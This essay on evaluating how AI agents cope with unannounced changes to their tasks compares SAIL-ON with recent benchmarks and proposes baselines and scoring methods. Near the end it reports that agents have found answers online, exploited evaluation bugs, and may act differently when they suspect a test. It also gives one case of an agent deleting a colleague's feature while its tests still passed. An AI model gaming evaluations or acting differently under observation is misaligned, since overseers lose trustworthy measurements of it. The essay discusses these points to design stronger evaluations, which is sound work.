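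The 2021 Monopoly results come close to this. With equal numbers of easy, medium and hard class novelties, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent has an average win rate of 55.0%, against 54.5% for the best competing results. If half the novelties had been hard and a quarter each easy and medium, the averages would have been about 48% and 52%, and the agent would have fallen behind. (The best competitor may not have been the same team at every level.)

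In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues describe the same problem in AI testing generally. They imagine an agent that reaches its target in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials with the target directly in front of the agent and it succeeds in all of them, its success rate rises to 95%, although it navigates no better.

Some researchers recommend recording the features that should make each test harder and plotting success against them. They tried this on 68 agents from a competition in which programs search for rewards in a simulated arena. Two agents had similar overall success rates, but one did well whenever the reward was large and close, while the other succeeded and failed with no clear pattern. Someone choosing between them would probably prefer the predictable one.

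Even in these simple tasks, the features predicted success only weakly. The correlation with passing was −0.20 for distance to the reward, −0.19 for a reward behind the agent and −0.13 for a smaller reward. Most SAIL-ON novelties would be harder to describe this way, because a change such as a new rule about auctions lacks the obvious scale that distance has.

Burnell and colleagues also suggest grouping tests with similar features and giving each group equal weight, so that 1,000 extra easy trials in one group wouldn't change the result. SAIL-ON evaluators could do this by averaging the trials for each novelty before averaging across novelties. They would still have to decide which novelties to include, and whether five color changes should count as five novelties or one. Publishing the score for each novelty would let readers apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

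## What can tests of today's AI agents take from SAIL-ON?

Evaluators can still use the core of a SAIL-ON trial, in which a familiar task changes without warning and the agent gets separate scores for noticing the change and for coping with it. But they need a new baseline and stronger precautions against leaks, because most of today's agents are language models that type commands, call software tools or choose moves. Nobody can list all the text such a model was trained on, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

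### An unfamiliar task or a familiar one that changes

An agent that has to play a board game nobody has described to it has every reason to experiment, because it doesn't know the rules. If it is instead playing chess and rooks start to move like bishops halfway through the game, it has no obvious reason to experiment, and a rule it learned long ago now leads it to the wrong move.

Both situations are new to the agent, but only the chess game has a change point. The unfamiliar game has no period before a change in which the agent could raise a false alarm, and no moment from which to measure its delay in detecting one.

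The best-known current test of unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The agent sees a grid of colored squares and gets no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time.

A model can do very well on such games and still do badly when a familiar task changes. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in one of two set-ups, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same model programming tasks and changed some partway through. It succeeded in 67% of the unchanged runs and 25% of the changed ones. Puzzles and programming are too different to compare 99.9% with 25% directly, but the drop from 67% to 25% occurred on the same programming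 tasks, and nobody could have predicted it from the puzzle score.

### Changing a programming task partway through

In Huang and colleagues' test, the agent starts on an ordinary job, such as fixing a reported fault in open-source software. At a scheduled point, the evaluators save its files, its tools and the history it can see. They then continue the job twice from that save, once with no change ("clean") and once with a change ("shifted"). For example, another programmer might edit the same code, a tool might start to require a different format, or the user might revise the goal. The test has 120 such scenarios, covering 12 kinds of change.

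Some of the test's changes reach the agent in a message, some as an altered file or tool response, and some as information it finds only if it looks. An overall average therefore combines results on changes the agent is told about with results on changes it has to discover. SAIL-ON tested the two kinds of change separately.

Each change comes at one of nine points, set by how far a reference solution has progressed. The agent doesn't have to follow that solution, so at the same point one agent may be nearly done while another has barely started. Timing mattered a lot for some systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both continuations about 20 percentage points less often when the change came at one of the last three points than at one of the first three, while a few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes.

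An agent that finishes before the change arrives gets full credit. This seems fair to the agent, but it makes the score a less clear measure of adaptation. The model MiniMax-M3 has a "paired success rate" of 6.2%, higher than its 6.0% success rate after changes. The paired rate can be higher only because it includes early finishes.

Evaluators can also use the two continuations to calculate a retention rate, the share of clean successes that the agent repeats in the shifted continuation. GPT-6 Astra's was 30%. Some of the loss could be chance, because a language model may act differently each time it runs from the same save. But if an agent succeeds 67% of the time on average, it should repeat at least 67% of its successes in a second unchanged run, and more if some tasks are reliably easy for it, so chance alone can't explain a rate as low as 30%. For weaker systems, evaluators would need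 to run a second clean continuation to measure how much of the loss is due to chance.

All 17 systems had a paired success rate of zero on changes to tools or login sessions and on changes that made earlier evidence out of date. Huang and colleagues required every scenario to have at least one workable solution, so these scenarios may be very hard. The zeros could also come from an overly strict check, and results from human programmers would help show which explanation is right. These two kinds of change make up a sixth of the overall score but currently don't help distinguish the systems.

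The test also catches a kind of failure that SAIL-ON's performance scores would have missed. In one case, a colleague added a feature to the code while the agent was working. The agent used the feature at first, then deleted it while fixing the original fault. All 39 of the original tests passed despite the deletion.

### Hidden rule changes and false alarms

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to SAIL-ON's secrecy. The agent makes a series of decisions in a field such as finance or cybersecurity, each time choosing among four actions that range from mild to drastic. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can investigate the rule by submitting made-up cases and seeing how well each action would work.

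Partway through an episode, the evaluators replace one factor in the rule with another and reverse the effect of a third. In a cybersecurity task, for example, the time of day might start to matter instead of the number of failed logins. The agent doesn't know when the rule will change, or whether it will, because the evaluators also run episodes without a change. SAIL-ON agents, by contrast, apparently knew that every trial contained one change.

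The eight models scored 6.2 points higher on average when nothing changed, on a scale where random choices get 0 and perfect ones get 100. The evaluators also asked each agent which factors mattered, just before the change and again at the end, and used the answers to score how accurately it had identified the change. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest, at 64%, and GPT-6 Sol got 48%.

None of the six main scores measures detection delay or false alarms, but one could serve as a rough substitute. Wang and colleagues count how often an agent repeats an old query after the change, which may be a sign that it doubts what it learned earlier. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this about 16 times per episode and GPT-6 Luna less than once. Counting repeated queries in the unchanged episodes as well would show whether an agent checks because it suspects a change or checks all the time.

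False alarms are a serious problem for agents that use software, because tools often fail temporarily. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) includes both random failures, such as timeouts, and lasting changes in how tools behave. An agent that can't tell them apart may abandon a good method after a timeout or keep retrying a command that can no longer work. If the tools in a test never failed before the change, detection would be too easy, because the first error would reveal it.

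Singh and colleagues instead make the change before the task begins, so their tests have no change point. The agent still starts with assumptions from its training. The table compares these designs with SAIL-ON's.

| Test | When the change comes | What the agent is told | Unchanged comparison | How evaluators score detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-ON | After a run of ordinary instances | Nothing, or when the change comes | Baseline agent before the change | Correct detections, false alarms and delay |
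| Huang and colleagues | Partway through one task | Depends on the change | Same agent from the same save | Not among the main scores |
| Wang and colleagues | Partway through a series of decisions | Nothing | Separate episodes with no change | Accuracy in identifying the change |
| Singh and colleagues | Before the task begins | Nothing, or exactly what changed | Same task without the change | Another model reads the logs |

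### How to ask about a change without giving it away

SAIL-ON agents reported the probability of a change after every instance. This was harmless because their builders had designed them to report it. But asking a language model after each step whether the world has changed effectively tells it to look for changes.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping their questions and the agent's answers out of the history that the agent sees afterward. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each agent's record turn by turn and judge whether the agent had recognized the change, diagnosed it and revised its approach, so they didn't have to ask the agent anything. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized about 80% of the changes, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. SAIL-ON's agents also often detected a change without being able to cope with it. Singh and colleagues'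 results call for some caution because GPT-5.5 judged its own records as well as the other agents'.

Evaluators could combine the two methods by saving the agent's state after each step, asking a copy whether anything has changed, and then deleting the copy. The agent doing the task would never see the question. Evaluators could calculate every SAIL-ON detection score, including delay, from the copies' answers, but the extra runs would take more compute.

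### Hidden games and what developers know

ARC-AGI-3, like SAIL-ON, is designed to limit what developers know about the test. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models over the internet and guards the other half more closely for its competition. The foundation refuses to report official scores on the public games and released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

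An early experiment shows why. The foundation hired researchers to build a harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The researchers saw only three of the public games while they worked, and the foundation then tried harnesses of this kind on the rest. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Someone who had seen only the first result would have thought the problem was solved, like the Monopoly researcher who tested her agent on her own color changes.

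SAIL-ON's evaluators could have used two of the foundation's checks. To rule out impossible games, the foundation has ten members of the public try each one and accepts it only if at least two complete it. The foundation also checks whether one program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the games are probably too similar. A similar check would have shown how closely the hidden Angry Birds novelties resembled the published samples.

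The harness had a large effect on scores. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses and reports their results separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with the other, which uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that people widely compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Comparing performance before and after a change would be just as misleading if the harness changed too.

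When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the provider's features, and the winner of the separate competition had scored 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A high score is still good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game from scratch, but the best systems now score too high for the test to measure much further improvement.

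### A few long tasks in the real world

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend almost the opposite of a SAIL-ON experiment. They give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting, let people help it past obstacles, and study its logs instead of calculating an average. They use "open-world" to mean that the work takes place outside a sealed test environment, whereas in SAIL-ON the term meant that the rules could change.

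In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It forgot where the correct login details were and made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and one of these errors required a person to step in. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest went on checking the app's status.

Nobody invented the surprises in this task, so they couldn't reflect an evaluator's habits. Evaluators can also read the logs to find out what SAIL-ON's scores didn't show, such as whether an agent adapted to a change or never depended on the old rule.

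But one run can't show how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to find out what agents can do at their best. Running the test 900 times, the number of trials Pinto and colleagues gave each Angry Birds agent, would cost $900,000 at $1,000 a run. There is also no unchanged version of the App Store for comparison. And a person who helps a stuck agent may be doing the adapting that a SAIL-ON trial would measure.

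The two methods work well in sequence. Evaluators could watch a few long real tasks to learn which assumptions fail in practice, then build repeatable trials around those failures. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suggest that their evaluations could be a first step toward new benchmarks. For example, a long run might reveal that an agent filing expense claims keeps using a form after the company has replaced it. Evaluators could then run a hundred trials, replacing different forms at different points, to measure how often the agent notices the change.

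### What a language model may already know

Agent builders in SAIL-ON were supposed to train their agents only on ordinary instances. Nobody can apply this rule to a language model whose training data may include house rules for Monopoly, the published code for GNOME's extra dice, and papers describing SAIL-ON's novelties.

A model may recognize a test from its training data even when the test's name is removed. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct color code for an earlier version of the foundation's puzzles, although the instructions mentioned neither the test nor the code. The model had probably seen a lot of similar data in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes the same risk with the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its experiments left out the test's name and each game's label, but a newer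 model might still recognize a game by how it looks or behaves.

A change the model learned about in training can still be a fair test, because the agent has to notice that it has happened. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves its work in a folder, assuming it has permission to do so. If evaluators block that folder, they violate the agent's assumption, even though such restrictions are common and any capable model has learned about them. To test whether an agent can handle something nobody has ever described, evaluators would have to invent a new rule and keep it secret.

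The same group also offers a way to find these assumptions. They have GPT-5.5 solve a task and list what its solution depended on, then change the task to break one of those things. They keep the changed task only if the original solution fails and an adapted one works. SAIL-ON's evaluators could only guess at an agent's assumptions, whereas these changes target a real solution. The other models ran into the changed part in 91% to 99% of their attempts. However, GPT-5.5 supplied the solutions, wrote the changes and was also one of the models tested. This could lower its score, because the changes targeted its own assumptions. But the group also discarded every changed task that GPT-5.5 never solved, which could raise its score.

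Once a method for generating changes is public, developers can soon use it to make training data. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of a small model's 8,000 training tasks with changed versions of the other half, its success rate rose from 11% to 30% on new changed tasks from the same collection, but only from 2.7% to 5% on changed tasks from a different collection. The model may have learned mostly about the first collection and its typical changes. It may also have been too weak to complete many tasks in the other collection, changed or not.

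Evaluators therefore need to write new changes for each round of testing. They should also treat a change as used once they have run it on a company's servers, because the company may then have a record of it. SAIL-ON's Monopoly team could reuse its private library because it collected the agents and ran them itself. Evaluators can still do this with models that anyone can download.

### What could stand in for the baseline agent?

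Evaluators can't make a SAIL-ON-style baseline by switching off a language model's ability to adapt, because the model uses the same general abilities to do a task and to deal with surprises.

An older model is a poor substitute because it can adapt too, so the comparison would mostly show how much models have improved. Limiting the same model's memory would make it harder for the model to learn from one instance to the next, but would also lower its ordinary performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A baseline without them would be worse at the task before anything had changed.

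A recording of the agent's own work might serve better. This is a suggestion, not an established method. The evaluators would save the agent's state, let it finish the unchanged task, and then run exactly the same commands in the changed environment. The recording has all of the agent's ordinary skill and can't adapt. Evaluators could then compare four results, shown here with invented numbers:

| Run | Success rate |
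|---|---|
| Agent, no change | 70% |
| Recording of that run, after the change | 10% |
| Agent, after an unannounced change | 40% |
| Agent, told exactly what changed | 60% |

The change would have cost an agent that couldn't adapt 60 points (70 − 10). The real agent lost only 30, so it recovered half of the possible loss:

- share recovered = (agent after the change − recording) / (agent with no change − recording) = (40 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 0.5

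Telling the agent what had changed would recover another 20 points, which it lost by working out the change too late or not at all. It would lose the last 10 points even if it knew about the change. Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison without the recording. On one set of tasks, telling the agents what had changed recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average.

The formula divides by zero if the recording does as well as the agent did without a change. In that case the change did no harm, so there was nothing to recover from. If the recording does only slightly worse, the result will be unreliable, and evaluators should report the four success rates instead.

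The method needs an environment that evaluators can save and restore, so it wouldn't work in the App Store. A recording could also fail for a trivial reason, such as a command containing a temporary file name that differs between runs. Evaluators could catch this by first replaying the recording in an unchanged copy of the environment. In a game with dice, a fixed list of moves wouldn't make sense. Instead, the agent could write its strategy as a program before the change, and the evaluators could run that program afterward.

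### Agents that recognize a test or look for the answers

Kejriwal and Thomas trusted the builders of SAIL-ON's agents not to exploit accidental clues in the data. Today, an agent may look for such clues itself, even if its builders are honest. Kapoor and colleagues note that agents have found answers online and exploited bugs in evaluations.

Some of SAIL-ON's software would be unsuitable for testing a language model. In the Minecraft-based domain, for instance, every reply under system detection carried the label "Uninformed". A program built to gather wood would ignore the label, but a language model could take it as a sign that it was in an experiment with a hidden change.

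Evaluators now have to protect a test from the agent as well as from its builders. They should remove such labels and keep the change schedule, the grading code and the answers on a machine the agent can't reach. They should also check the logs for attempts to access this material, and discard the score if an attempt succeeded. They can't rely on a promise from the builders instead, because the builders may not know what their agent will do.

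An agent can also distort the results without breaking any rules. If it suspects it is being tested on hidden changes, it may double-check every file and tool and detect changes it would miss in ordinary work. Evaluators can reduce the benefit of this checking by including many trials with no change and counting the time the agent wastes on checks. They could also warn the agent in some trials that something may change. If it does much better with the warning, its score depends heavily on suspicion, so a high score from an agent that recognized the test would be weak evidence of how it performs in everyday work.

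### Testing whether agents get better at handling change

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning it gets better at handling harmful events after experiencing them. Their example is the immune system. A merely robust system withstands such events but doesn't improve.

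Robustness, detection, characterization and adaptation require different tests. To measure robustness, evaluators need only compare performance with and without a change, and the agent doesn't have to report anything. To measure detection, they must introduce the change at an unpredictable point and include some trials without a change. To measure characterization, they must have the agent describe the change. To measure adaptation, they must give the agent enough novel instances to learn from.

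SAIL-ON's protocol covers most of this, but it can't test for antifragility. Such a test has to measure the effect of an agent's past experience, and the protocol erases that experience by resetting the agent after every trial.

Evaluators could instead put an agent through ten different changes in a row without a reset, and also give the tenth change to a fresh copy. Suppose the fresh copy takes eight games to recover and the experienced agent takes three. If the gap remains when other copies are given the changes in a different order, the agent has probably become better at adapting. The changes would have to be quite different from one another, or the agent might just be remembering an earlier solution. Most language-model agents would have to keep their experience in notes or saved history, so the choice of harness could determine the result.

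After the tenth change, the test should run for a long stretch without another. An agent that has met ten changes in a row may have learned to expect an eleventh, which would lead it to raise false alarms during that stretch.
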